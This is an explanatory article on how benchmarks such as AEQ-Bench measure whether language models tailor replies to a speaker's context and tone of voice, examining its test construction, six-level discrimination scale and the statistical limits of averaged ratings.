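# Measuring whether a language model adapts its replies to context and emotion or only varies a template

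## What it means for a reply to be adapted to a person's situation and feelings

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, and some newer models can also process and produce speech. People use these models to talk about quarrels and bad news as well as to do office work, and researchers have begun to test how well the replies fit the person. Some of these tests check whether a model replies differently when the same words come from someone in a different situation or mood, and whether the difference helps.

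*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for omni-modal models, which accept text and audio, often images too, and may answer in speech. Each of its 1,885 items pairs a recorded remark with a short written summary of the situation or earlier conversation. In one context for the remark "Then just give him some money", the speaker is talking about a struggling relative, and the money is personal help. In another, the conversation is about backing a political candidate, and the money is a campaign contribution.

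If someone says they are giving money to a relative, a useful reply might discuss how much they can spare, or whether to call the money a gift or a loan. That wouldn't help someone giving money to a political candidate, who may need to know the legal limits on donations. A reply like "That's generous, just be sure you can afford it" isn't wrong in either case, but only because it leaves out everything that would make it useful.

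Tone of voice can change the meaning of a remark as much as context does. In another example, Luo and colleagues keep the context fixed and vary how the speaker sounds when saying "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems". The remark conveys frustration and a need for validation when the speaker sounds angry, but a calm delivery suggests a practical view of conflict, so a soothing reply would not fit. Pitch, pace and pauses are paralinguistic cues, which carry information in the voice rather than the words. An emotional cue is anything in the input, whether in words or voice, that shows how the user feels.

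The speaker doesn't ask for anything in any of these cases, and Luo and colleagues use this to distinguish empathy from following instructions. Someone who remarks that a café is up a steep hill may be worried about getting there, and a good listener notices this without being asked for help. Luo and colleagues add that most everyday talk is informational or neutral, so empathy often means giving practical help that suits the other person's aims, without mirroring their emotions.

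### Staying the same, varying and adapting

Three pairs of invented replies to the money remark show what can happen when the context changes.

| | Struggling relative | Political candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Same | "That's generous. Make sure you can afford it." | "That's generous. Make sure you can afford it." |
| Varied | "That's generous. Make sure you can afford it." | "How kind of you. Just keep an eye on your budget." |
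| Adapted | "If he'd be embarrassed to take cash, you could pay one of his bills." | "Check the legal limit on donations before you send anything." |

Variation is any difference between a model's replies to different inputs, whatever the cause. Adaptation is variation that results from a relevant cue and makes the reply fit that cue better. A reader can see variation by comparing two replies, and a program can count the changed words. Adaptation has to be inferred, because the two replies alone don't show whether the cue caused the difference or whether the difference improved the fit.

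Two replies can differ for reasons other than context. Models commonly choose each word with some randomness, so the same input can produce different wordings on different runs. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used this kind of sampling. The "varied" pair in the table could arise this way even if the context had no influence. To attribute the difference to context, an evaluator needs some idea of what the model would have said if only the context had been different.

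A reply can change in response to an emotional cue and still not suit the person. If a model picks up the anger in the remark about the quarrel and tells the speaker to calm down, the cue has changed the reply, but probably for the worse.

In-between cases are also common enough to cause problems. A model might write "It's thoughtful of you to want to support your cousin" in one context and "to support your candidate" in the other, then give the same general advice both times. Only the noun depends on the context. Adaptation therefore comes in degrees, and AEQ-Bench grades it on a six-level scale from identical content to contextually adapted wording, with "template-like" one step below the top.

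### Templates in words, sentences and moves

A template is a fixed pattern that a model reuses across inputs. The easiest templates to spot are repeated words and phrases. Luo and colleagues noticed that the omni-modal model Qwen2.5-Omni frequently opened its replies with "well" and reused phrases such as "but you know".

A sentence template keeps the same grammatical structure while some of its words change. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) quote a model telling someone who flies into a rage over a video game, "It's understandable to feel passionate about something you enjoy". The same template could also produce "It's understandable to feel torn about lending money to family", and a check for repeated phrases would catch only "It's understandable to feel".

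Templates can also exist above the level of the sentence, in the conversational moves a reply makes and their order. In Luo and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, tended to analyse the situation, then make suggestions, then finish with a question. Gueorguieva and colleagues call a single supportive move a tactic and distinguish ten of them, including paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. Many replies can paraphrase, validate and then advise, in that order, while using different words.

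These levels can vary independently, which matters when judging any claim that a model "just uses a template". A model can change every word of a reply and keep the same moves. It can also keep the moves and adapt their content to the situation. For example, GPT-4o's suggestions about a relative may have nothing in common with its suggestions about a candidate, although both come second in the reply. Similarly, doctors ask about symptoms before they advise, and few patients mind the fixed order if the advice is for them. A template of moves leaves a good deal of room to adapt the content, but very little remains if the template also fixes the advice.

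### Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and delivery

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's perspective, including what they feel, from affective empathy, which is having an emotional response of one's own to that feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on standardized psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below human participants on tests of affective empathy.

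What an affective score means for a computer program is open to dispute. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite scholars who hold that AI has no emotions and so cannot truly empathize, and instead study the language of its replies. People, too, can feel empathy without putting it into words, and the words are all the other person in a text conversation can see. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) asked 968 participants to comfort a language model that was playing someone with realistic troubles. Across 2,904 conversations, the participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it.

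Recognizing an emotion is also different from using it in a reply. Bollepally and colleagues looked for both inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and redefined affective empathy for this purpose as producing an appropriate response. They first trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity as it processed short descriptions of emotional situations. The best classifier identified the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words of the descriptions, so the internal activity reflected somewhat more than vocabulary. The researchers then measured how closely the user's message and the model's reply each matched the internal pattern for the user's emotion. Average similarity fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply. It fell most for "furious" and "angry" but rose for "grateful".

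The experiment shows that information about an emotion can be present inside a model but weaker in what it writes. This doesn't establish that the model registers anger and then fails to respond to it, because a good reply to a furious person should not itself sound furious. The drop in similarity would look the same whether the model was calming the user or ignoring them, so one still has to read the reply to judge whether it fits.

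A spoken reply can also be divided into content, which is what the model says, and delivery, which is how it sounds. Luo and colleagues give the example "It was a curious coincidence", which expresses surprise or delight in a warm voice and scepticism in a cool, sarcastic one. A model could adapt its tone to each situation while repeating a stock sentence, or adapt its words while speaking in a flat tone. AEQ-Bench rates delivery separately and assesses variation across contexts and tones from the text alone.

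### Empathic accuracy

Luo and colleagues justify the demand for different replies by citing research on empathic accuracy, psychologist William Ickes's term for the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes a typical experiment, in which researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking and feeling, and what they believe the other person was thinking and feeling. Independent raters compare each guess with what the other person reported.

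The scoring is simple. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a guess earned 0 points if its content was different from the real thought, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same:

accuracy = points earned ÷ points possible × 100

Someone who earns 6 of the 20 possible points in ten guesses scores 30%. That is an ordinary result, since human accuracy is about 25–35% according to the encyclopedia.

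Measures of how accurately someone reads another person do not score kindness. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent in order to take the opponent's money, and reports calls to drop the word "empathic" for this reason. Zaki (2008) noted that measures of affective empathy, or how much people feel for others, had shown no consistent relationship with accuracy.

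To score well with this method, someone must correctly judge what a particular person is thinking at a particular moment. Making the same guess about everyone works only to the extent that people are thinking the same thing, but people in similar situations often are. In 1955 Lee Cronbach raised this problem with an older empathy test, objecting that a person could do well on it with an accurate picture of the "generalized other". The encyclopedia gives the example of a test-taker who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident. If the belief is true, the test-taker will score well on Harvard graduates without paying attention to any of them.

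Ickes's method does not remove the difficulty, because stereotyped guesses can be accurate. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, had 326 White American students infer the thoughts of Middle Eastern men from filmed interviews. The researchers expected stereotyped guesses to be less accurate, but students who made more of them were more accurate. An earlier study they discuss found the same for guesses about new mothers, especially when the mothers' thoughts were typical. Similarly, a language model could use a template that suits most people who are upset. The template would be right quite often, but it would tend to fail people in unusual situations.

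*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* uses a distinction from research on how people judge one another. Tracking accuracy is the degree to which a judgment moves with the thing it is about, and directional bias is the tendency to sit above or below it. In replies, adaptation is a matter of tracking, while warmth toward every user is a matter of level, so a model could be very warm without adapting to a user's situation or feelings at all.

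Luo and colleagues cite Ickes (2000), *On the difficulty of distinguishing "good" and "poor" perceivers*, for the idea that empathic accuracy involves telling subtle differences apart according to context, but the paper supports this less directly than the citation suggests. Its two studies examine why psychologists had found it so hard to identify traits that go with being an accurate perceiver. The best candidate was verbal intelligence. Luo and colleagues themselves added the rule that a model's replies should differ across contexts. The rule is a reasonable extension, but it leaves out the standard for judging empathic accuracy, which is the other person's own report. AEQ-Bench has no such report, because a GPT model wrote the contexts to go with existing recordings. Its rating of variation compares replies with one another, and replies can differ a great deal without any of them being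 right about the speaker.

### Why one well-liked reply is not enough

The question matters in practice because many people now turn to chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots this way. Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Figures are higher in surveys of narrower groups. In a study of adults who use generative AI, nearly a third had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

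People also tend to like AI-written replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured them over human-written ones for perceived empathy. But each rating applies to a single reply. Someone who is told that their feelings make sense and is given sensible suggestions cannot tell whether the next person, with quite a different trouble, received the same reassurance and suggestions. Both may sincerely give top marks, so an evaluator has to compare the two replies to find out whether the model distinguished between them.

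## Building the test: the same words in different contexts and tones

Evaluators keep the user's words the same, change one cue and compare the replies. They learn little from the comparison if the inputs differ in many ways at once. For example, almost any model will answer three paragraphs about a divorce differently from a one-sentence complaint about a late train, and the reason could be the topic, the length or a single word.

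In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) build each item from one transcript, two recordings of it in different tones, and two replies, each suited to one of the recordings. The models they test choose between these replies instead of writing their own. A model that attends only to the words gets the same input both times, so if it prefers the same reply both times, it will be right once and wrong once, however well it understands the words. If such a model writes its own replies, they should differ only by random variation, which an evaluator can measure by running one input several times. Keeping the words fixed also prevents unintended changes in meaning, such as when a remark reworded to sound more upset becomes a leading question.

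Speech researchers used the same method long before chatbots. In the Berlin Emotional Speech Dataset (2005), ten actors speak ten sentences in seven emotions, so researchers can study the voice separately from the words. StyleTalk, a 2024 dataset by Lin and colleagues, applied the method to replies by pairing the same words with speaking styles that call for different answers. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) credits StyleTalk for the contrasting pairs in its benchmark, such as "I just bumped into my ex" in a surprised or a sad voice. StyleTalk covered only the few speaking styles that Microsoft's speech software could produce, and its replies were text. AEQ-Bench also varies the tone, but it uses human voices and varies the context too.

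### Context variation and tone variation

In context variation, a model receives the same recording two or three times, each time with a different written context. In tone variation, the written context stays the same and the model receives one sentence spoken in four tones: amused, angry, disgusted and neutral. Luo and colleagues took the recordings from three existing collections.

| Collection | What changes within a group | Groups | Items |
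|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 3 contexts for one recording | 281 | 843 |
| GigaSpeech | 2 contexts for one recording | 303 | 606 |
| EmoV-DB | 4 tones in one context | 109 | 436 |
| Total | | 693 | 1,885 |

Variation only exists within a group, so for this purpose the benchmark has 693 test cases, and only 109 of them concern tone.

*MELD* (2018) collects dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends*. It supplies emotional everyday speech, since sitcoms usually contain more emotion than other series or films, according to *SemEval-2024 Task 3* (2024). GigaSpeech comes from podcasts and YouTube and adds more formal speech on a wider range of subjects. Luo and colleagues gave each MELD recording three contexts and each GigaSpeech recording two, because short everyday remarks fit more situations than specialised ones. EmoV-DB contains studio recordings of people reading sentences aloud in a set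 emotion.

Changing the context can change which part of a remark matters. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the recording mentions people over a certain age and a site of more than an acre. When the user plans to visit the store, the mention of age hints at a worry about wheelchair access, and a good reply offers help with access. When the user wants investment information, the acreage matters more, and a good reply suggests other large properties.

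The user gives no instruction in either case, which makes the reply harder to mark. It is easy to mark a reply against an instruction such as "check whether the store has a ramp", but a user who mentions older people may be thinking about wheelchairs, parking, or nothing in particular. The distinction between empathy and following instructions is less clear in some items than in others, since Luo and colleagues class 900 of the 1,885 items as "asking for help" and the other 985 as chatting.

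In the quarrel example of tone variation, the model receives a written context and then a recording of "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems", spoken either angrily or calmly. The two recordings have identical transcripts, so the model must detect the difference in tone, infer the speaker's attitude from it, and write a reply that suits that attitude. A suitable reply to the angry speaker might be "That sounds as if it's been building up. What happened?", and one to the calm speaker might be "It can clear the air, if both people know what they're arguing about". A failure at any of these three steps has the same visible result, two very similar replies.

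A model can adapt its replies to context without using tone, because the context is text and a transcript preserves the words of the remark. A model that processed only the text could therefore adapt well on every MELD and GigaSpeech item, and these make up more than three-quarters of the benchmark's 1,885 items. It could get a high average score even if its replies never changed with tone.

### From recordings to test items

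Luo and colleagues started with the recordings and then devised situations in which someone might say them. They first removed unclear speech, requests for physical action ("pick up my friends"), tasks that need calculation or planning, and remarks aimed at a particular person, such as "You are the most charming woman in the world". They filtered MELD and EmoV-DB by hand and used a GPT model for the early rounds of filtering GigaSpeech. These exclusions suit a chatbot, which cannot perform physical actions. They also rule out remarks made to a relative during a family dispute, though the written context can still include family troubles. Personal life and feelings remain the largest topic, with 821 items, followed by work with 448 and relationships with 205.

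A GPT model then wrote the contexts, which average 17 to 30 words depending on the collection. It also wrote a reference reply and an explanation of why each remark made sense in its context. Three annotators with expertise in linguistics checked the results, judged about 70% of the contexts coherent, and revised the rest by hand, which would be roughly 470 of the 1,558.

The annotators checked that each context could plausibly lead to the remark. For context variation, they also checked that the contexts for one recording differed in meaning. For tone variation, they checked that the shared context could explain all four tones. This last condition is quite hard to meet, because a context of about twenty words has to give the speaker a reason for every tone, including both disgust and amusement. The EmoV-DB sentences are also literary in style, so the GPT model had to find situations in which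 someone would say them in conversation.

### Does the cue change the right reply?

None of these checks establishes that the right reply changes with the cue. Two contexts can differ in meaning and still call for the same answer, and an amused speaker may need the same reply as a matter-of-fact one. Yang and colleagues explicitly require that the right reply change with the cue, so they exclude questions like "Who is the president of the US?", which has the same answer in any tone of voice. If a test of variation includes such items, it rates a model that changes its reply for no good reason above one that sensibly repeats itself.

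AEQ-Bench has one reference reply for each tone, which shows that a writer can produce four different replies, but the reply to the amused speaker might suit the neutral one just as well. A researcher can find out by giving people one recording and two replies and asking which reply fits.

Miller and colleagues had seven students from outside the research judge 50 items each, using single remarks in synthetic voices. The students were told to attend to the speaker's emotion and tone. They chose the intended reply between 54% and 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Four of the seven scores were within the margin of error of 50%. One of the researchers got 25 out of 25 right on items that someone else had constructed, so a listener who knew what to listen for could hear the cues. But if most ordinary listeners can barely tell which reply belongs to which tone, it is hard to fault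 a model for not varying its replies.

The same researchers had far better results with longer conversations. The user becomes frustrated at one of two points, after the assistant has failed at one of two tasks, and each possible reply addresses one of the failures. Four students chose the correct reply 88.5–93.9% of the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that a change of tone within a conversation is easier to hear than the emotion of an isolated remark. The tone also determines which failure needs an apology. AEQ-Bench's tone items have a written context, which should help, but each has only one spoken remark, with no earlier speech for comparison. Its annotators confirmed that a tone could be explained, which is a weaker requirement than that a listener can pick the right reply.

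### Words that give the emotion away

Yang and colleagues require neutral wording. They contrast "Wow, that's surprising", which expresses surprise even in writing, with "I just got a call from my boss", which could fit almost any mood. *StyleBench* (2026), a test of how well speech models control their own speaking style, also avoids explicit emotion words in its emotional dialogues.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked models to name a speaker's emotion from a list. When words and voice expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, was right 38.8% of the time from the transcript alone and 40.2% from the transcript and recording together. The recording added almost nothing, so the score on those items is very weak evidence of listening. When the words were neutral and only the voice carried emotion, the model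 was right 34.9% of the time from the recording, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Only these neutral sentences showed that the model could hear some of the emotion in the voice.

Leaks of this kind matter less when the evaluator compares replies to the same words. The quarrel remark isn't neutral, since "quarrel" and "problems" already suggest trouble. A model that ignored the voice could offer sympathy and seem perceptive about the angry speaker, but the comparison would show that it offered the calm speaker the same sympathy. Emotional wording causes a different problem in this comparison, because a furious sentence in an amused voice sounds sarcastic or odd, and the tones are no longer equally believable readings of the words. The EmoV-DB sentences should mostly avoid this, because they come from a set of emotionally neutral ones.

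Varying the context also has a weakness, because it changes far more than one cue. When the money goes to a political candidate instead of a relative, the topic, the relationship and the relevant law all change. A model that mentions donation limits may be responding to the speaker's position or only to the word "candidate". A stricter pair would keep the candidate in both contexts and change only whether the speaker can afford the donation.

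### Contexts from a model, tones from actors

Using a GPT model made it practical to write more than 1,500 contexts, but they may be tidier than real conversations. A summary of about twenty words contains little except what the reader needs, while real users mention the important fact in passing, three messages earlier, or not at all. The explanations could also have influenced the checking, because an annotator who reads a good reason for someone to say the remark in that situation may find the pairing more natural than a person who only hears it. In MELD, the actor delivered the line for the original scene, so a single performance has to suit three other situations.

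Models might also do better on material from their own family, and Luo and colleagues tested a GPT model among others. Miller and colleagues checked for a similar bias in their conversations, which they had built with Gemini. When they substituted GPT-generated annotations, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with Gemini models still ahead. This is somewhat reassuring, but their models chose between replies, and a bias could work differently when models write them.

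The tones in EmoV-DB are acted. *The Emotional Voices Database* (Adigwe, Tits and colleagues, 2018) describes how two women and two men read the English sentences in echo-free rooms, recording each emotion in separate sessions. The researchers chose emotions that actors could produce easily and encouraged them to add sounds such as yawns and bursts of disgust. For the amused recordings, they deliberately collected speech with laughter in it. Luo and colleagues left out the sleepy recordings, partly because of the yawns, but kept the amused ones. A model could recognize many of those from a chuckle without following pitch or pace.

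Acted emotional speech is fairly close to spontaneous emotional speech. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) compared the two using 1,877 voice clips from 23 datasets. Listeners rated spontaneous speech as more genuinely emotional, even when the emotions were equally intense, but there were few acoustic differences. Listeners identified strong spontaneous emotion about as well as listeners in earlier studies had identified acted emotion. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* reports that acted speech had a more variable melody than authentic recordings, and that professional actors came no closer to the authentic recordings than non-actors did.

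Intensity is probably the bigger difference. Juslin and colleagues note that studies with actors have tended to use strong emotions, while recordings of everyday speech mostly contain weak ones, because people control their voices around others. A model that can tell acted anger from acted amusement might still miss the irritation of someone trying to be polite. This matters for a chatbot because polite irritation is surely more common than rage.

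Evaluators cannot easily get tone variation from real conversations, because people rarely say the same sentence in four moods. They need an actor or a speech synthesizer instead. *Good vibrations* explains in its review of research on positive emotions in the voice that acted speech gives researchers more control but is less natural than spontaneous speech. To vary the context, evaluators can reuse one recording, such as a sentence from a podcast, and change only the text around it.

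## The six-level scale from identical content to adapted wording

Once a model has replied to every version of a remark, a rater judges how much the replies differ. Luo and colleagues call this rating "discrimination", in the sense of telling things apart. The rater reads all the replies in a group, such as a model's three replies to one recording in three contexts, and gives the group a single score.

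| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | | The reply is irrelevant or a repetition |
| 1 | No difference | The content is identical across inputs |
| 2 | Minor wording | The core content is the same, with small changes of wording |
| 3 | Some variations | Most of the content is the same, with isolated tailored parts |
| 4 | Mostly different | The replies differ significantly and adapt to the context |
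| 5 | Template-like | The differences are clear, but the wording is highly standardised |
| 6 | Contextually adapted | The differences are clear and diverse, and the varied wording suits the context and emotion |

The instructions are to score how much the content varies, and to give higher scores to more tailored replies. Most of the scale's difficulties arise because replies that vary a lot are often, but not always, well tailored.

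### One remark at every level

Suppose a user says "They've moved it to Friday". In one context, the user's mother has stopped taking her blood thinners for an operation scheduled for Wednesday, and the hospital has just phoned. In the other, the user was due to give a presentation on Wednesday and has written only half of it. The replies below are invented.

| Score | Operation | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
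| 1 | "Thanks for telling me. Friday isn't far off." | "Thanks for telling me. Friday isn't far off." |
| 2 | "Thanks for telling me. Friday isn't far off." | "Thanks for letting me know. Friday will soon be here." |
| 3 | "Friday isn't far off. I hope the operation goes well." | "Friday isn't far off. I hope the presentation goes well." |
| 4 | "Ask the hospital whether she should restart her blood thinners. Friday isn't far off." | "Start with the part you're least sure of. Friday isn't far off." |
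| 5 | "It sounds like the delay is a worry. It may help to ask the hospital whether she should restart her blood thinners." | "It sounds like the delay is a relief. It may help to start with the part you're least sure of." |
| 6 | "Oh no, just when she was ready. Did they tell you what to do about her blood thinners?" | "Lucky you! Which half have you written?" |

At level 3 the reply mentions the right event but offers nothing useful about it. At level 4 each user gets advice that wouldn't help the other, although both replies end with the same sentence. The level 5 replies give the same advice inside a fixed frame, "It sounds like the delay is" followed by "It may help to". The level 6 replies no longer use the frame, and the mood changes from dismay to pleasure.

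Pairs for levels 1 and 2 are easy to write, but pairs for level 4 are hard. Replies that differ significantly and adapt to the context tend to end up at level 6 unless they still have something in common, so the level 4 pair keeps a shared sentence. Level 3 can be confused with level 5. "I hope the operation goes well" and "I hope the presentation goes well" also fit a template with one gap to fill, so a rater who concentrates on the template might choose 5, while one who concentrates on the content would choose 3.

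### Does a template deserve a 5?

From level 1 to level 4, the score depends on how much of the content changes. Levels 5 and 6 both involve clear differences and are separated mainly by how standardised the wording is. As a result, a group with template-like wording scores higher than one at level 4, which Luo and colleagues describe as "significant differences, adapting to context".

There is a reasonable case for ranking template-like replies (level 5) as more changed than "mostly different" ones (level 4). Mostly different replies may still share some content, while template-like replies share only their phrasing. Level 5 may also serve the user better. Someone who needs to know about blood thinners loses little if the reply begins with "It sounds like", but a sentence of filler takes up space that could have held more advice.

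The descriptions only partly support this reading. "Clear" differences aren't obviously larger than "significant" ones, and only the description of level 4 mentions adapting to the context. Many groups will also fit both level 4 and level 5. If a model's replies differ significantly, adapt to the context and share a stock frame, the frame is the only reason to give them a 5 instead of a 4, so the model gains a point for its template.

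Luo and colleagues' comments also suggest that templates should lower the score. After interviewing their annotators, they report that the Qwen-Omni models tend to add "template-style sentences, resulting in less discrimination". Formulaic wording also lowers other AEQ-Bench ratings. A reply with clearly formulaic AI phrasing gets 3 out of 4 for naturalness, and formulaic support is rated "fair" instead of "good". On both scales the formulaic reply ranks just below the best one, as it does on the discrimination scale, but neither places it above a reply that has adapted to the situation.

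Swapping levels 4 and 5 wouldn't solve the problem. The level 5 replies about the operation and the presentation contain all the advice in the level 4 replies, with no filler, so it would be odd to rank them lower. No single order can work for every group of replies, because one group can adapt its content more and its wording less than another. The published order makes sense when the template covers only the phrasing, but not when it also covers part of the content. Luo and colleagues report good agreement between human raters, but the raters may have settled on a common reading of the levels, which wouldn't show that the order is right.

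The scale also has no suitable level for replies that differ greatly from each other but are wrong for their contexts. Suppose a model tells the user whose mother is waiting for an operation, "Great, two more days to relax!", and tells the user with the unfinished presentation, "I'm so sorry, you must be devastated." The content changes too much for levels 1 to 3. Levels 4 and 6 require replies that suit the context, and level 5 requires standardised wording. "Not applicable" doesn't fit either, since both replies are about the delay. A rater who has to choose a number will probably choose a high one, because the main question is how much the content varies.

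### What an average can hide

Luo and colleagues average the scores and convert them to a range from 0 to 1. Their published figures fit this formula:

normalised score = (average score − 1) ÷ 5

An average of 1 becomes 0, and an average of 6 becomes 1. GPT-4o's average of 4.22 becomes (4.22 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.644, which matches the published 0.64. This score means that the average group was slightly above "mostly different", which is 0.6 on the converted scale, not that GPT-4o adapted its replies in 64% of the groups.

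Each group counts once, however many replies it contains. GPT-4o averaged 4.85 on the MELD groups, 4.38 on the GigaSpeech groups and 2.17 on the EmoV-DB groups. Weighting these averages by the number of groups gives the published figure of 4.22, while weighting by the number of items would give 4.08.

Two very different models can both average 4.5. One scores 3 on half its groups and 6 on the other half, so it adapts fully to some remarks and hardly at all to others. The other scores 4 on half and 5 on half, so it changes most of what it says every time but never reaches the top level. A developer would want to know which model they had, since only the first ignores the context half the time.

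Luo and colleagues publish average scores but not the share of groups at each level. Qwen3-Omni, a newer relative of Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged 5.14 on the 281 MELD groups, which means that at least 14% of them (about 40) and at most 83% reached level 6. The share is 14% if all the other groups scored 5, and 83% if they all scored 1. An average of 5 or below is possible even if no group reached level 6, and 23 of the 27 averages that Luo and colleagues report for nine models on three collections are in that range.

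Groups rated "not applicable" add to the uncertainty. Luo and colleagues don't state whether they leave these groups out of the average or count them as low scores, or whether one irrelevant reply disqualifies a whole group. If a model fails on 25 of 100 groups and averages 4 on the rest, its overall average is 4 if the evaluator leaves out the failures, but 3.25 if each one counts as a 1. Failures can be this common. In a separate rating, Luo and colleagues classed 25% of replies from an older model, Qwen2-Audio, as failures, which included irrelevant replies and repetitions of the input.

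### Unequal steps

Averaging scores treats every step on the scale as equally large, but going from 1 to 2 takes a few changed words, while going from 3 to 4 means changing most of the content. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains that normalising scores doesn't correct for unequal steps. It cites a survey of research on computer-generated text in which 31 of 38 papers with rating scales of this kind treated the steps as equal, and only one justified doing so.

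Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that averages can rank two systems in the wrong order even when the steps are equal, because raters have to give whole numbers. Suppose a rater always rounds up. Model A's replies deserve 3.1 for each of two groups, and the rater gives them 4 both times. Model B's replies deserve 3.0 and 3.9, and the rater gives them 3 and 4. Model B is better, with a true average of 3.45 against 3.1, but its average rating is 3.5 and model A's is 4.

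Rounding can shift the gap between two models by at most one point. Much of that error should cancel out over hundreds of groups if reply quality is spread fairly evenly between the levels, but it can still affect close rankings. The nine models' overall averages on AEQ-Bench run from 3.73 to 4.86, so almost every pair is less than a point apart.

Some statistical methods don't assume equal steps between levels. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) uses ordered-probit models, which treat each score as a band on a continuous scale and estimate where the bands begin and end. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for scores from model judges, and argues that collecting more scores cannot fix the errors that come from assuming equal steps. Either method could allow for a large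 step between levels 3 and 4, but both take the order of the levels as given, so they can't show whether template-like replies should rank above mostly different ones.

Evaluators can also show how the scores are distributed. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) describes a display in which clicking on the low end of a distribution brings up the conversations with the worst predicted scores. A similar display for AEQ-Bench would let a reader see whether an average of 4.5 came from 3s and 6s, and then read the groups that scored 3.

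Converting scores to a common range is also risky because it makes ratings from different scales look comparable. Luo and colleagues give GPT-4o 0.98 for naturalness, which has four levels, and 0.64 for discrimination, which has six. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model that Luo and colleagues used to score discrimination. It graded the same answers by the same criteria on 13 numerical scales. After conversion to a common 0–100 range, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than ten points from those on a 0–5 scale.

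Some of the scales were deliberately odd, such as one from 0.74 to 1.48, but even switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved a fifth of the scores on an instruction-following test by more than ten points. Tasks that called for judgement were more sensitive to the choice of scale than tasks with checkable answers, and rating how far replies adapt calls for judgement. AEQ-Bench describes its levels in writing, which may make its scores steadier, but the gap between 0.98 and 0.64 is still weak evidence that GPT-4o is better at sounding natural than at varying its replies.

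### Noticing a change of feeling and responding well

*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-point scale for a related task, in which the user's emotion changes during a conversation and shows mainly in the voice. The rater judges only the model's last reply. In one example, a nervous user asks whether a university's admission results are out, hears that the application succeeded, and responds joyfully, speaking loudly and fast.

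| Score | Criterion | Reply in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catches the change and adapts both words and voice | Celebrates with the user in an excited voice |
| 3 | Catches the change, but with weak wording or a mechanical voice | Congratulates the user flatly and mentions enrolment deadlines |
| 2 | Reacts to a change but mistakes the emotion | Tells the user to calm down |
| 1 | Misses the change | Congratulates the user, gives the date to report and offers to check other universities |

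The reply that tells the user to calm down responds to the user's voice, and it would differ greatly from a reply to someone who sounded indifferent. Wang and colleagues score it only 2 because it treats joy as agitation. AEQ-Bench has no level for this kind of mistake, although a model that makes it has detected the cue and needs a different correction from a model that missed the cue.

Wang and colleagues also score formulaic wording differently. In tasks such as declining a request politely, a reply that broadly achieves its purpose in formulaic wording scores 3, while one with obviously inappropriate wording scores 2. Formulaic wording lowers a good reply's score by one point, and it never makes a reply score higher than one that suits the situation better.

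This scale combines two qualities as well, because a reply can get 3 for either weak wording or a mechanical voice. In three of Wang and colleagues' examples for other tasks, the replies that score 4 and 3 have the same words and differ only in how they sound, so a rater with only a transcript could not tell them apart. AEQ-Bench avoids this problem by rating delivery separately.

Wang and colleagues judge one reply at a time, so a model that answered all news with excited congratulations would still score 4 in the university example.

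People can apply these distinctions fairly well. Six graduate students chose the intended score for 82.5% of the items about changing emotions, compared with 27.8% for random choice. But Wang and colleagues had a language model write replies to match each of the four scores, so these replies are probably easier to sort than those that models give in ordinary use.

### Rating change and fit separately

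*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental abilities at once, requires each item in a marking scheme to test exactly one aspect of an answer and to be scored independently of the other items. Applying this rule to replies in different contexts splits a scale like AEQ-Bench's into two ratings.

Change describes the whole group:

- 0: the replies are the same
- 1: only the wording differs
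- 2: some of the content differs
- 3: most of the content differs

Fit describes each reply in its own context:

- 0: the reply is wrong for the situation
- 1: the reply is acceptable but generic
- 2: the reply deals with something this situation calls for

The next table gives both ratings for the invented replies about Friday. It includes the pair in which the model misreads both users' feelings, and a new pair in which the model tells both users, "Lucky you! What's left to prepare?"

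| Replies | AEQ-Bench score | Change | Fit: operation | Fit: presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical and generic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the event changes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Different advice, one shared sentence | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Different advice, stock frame | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Different content, fresh wording | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
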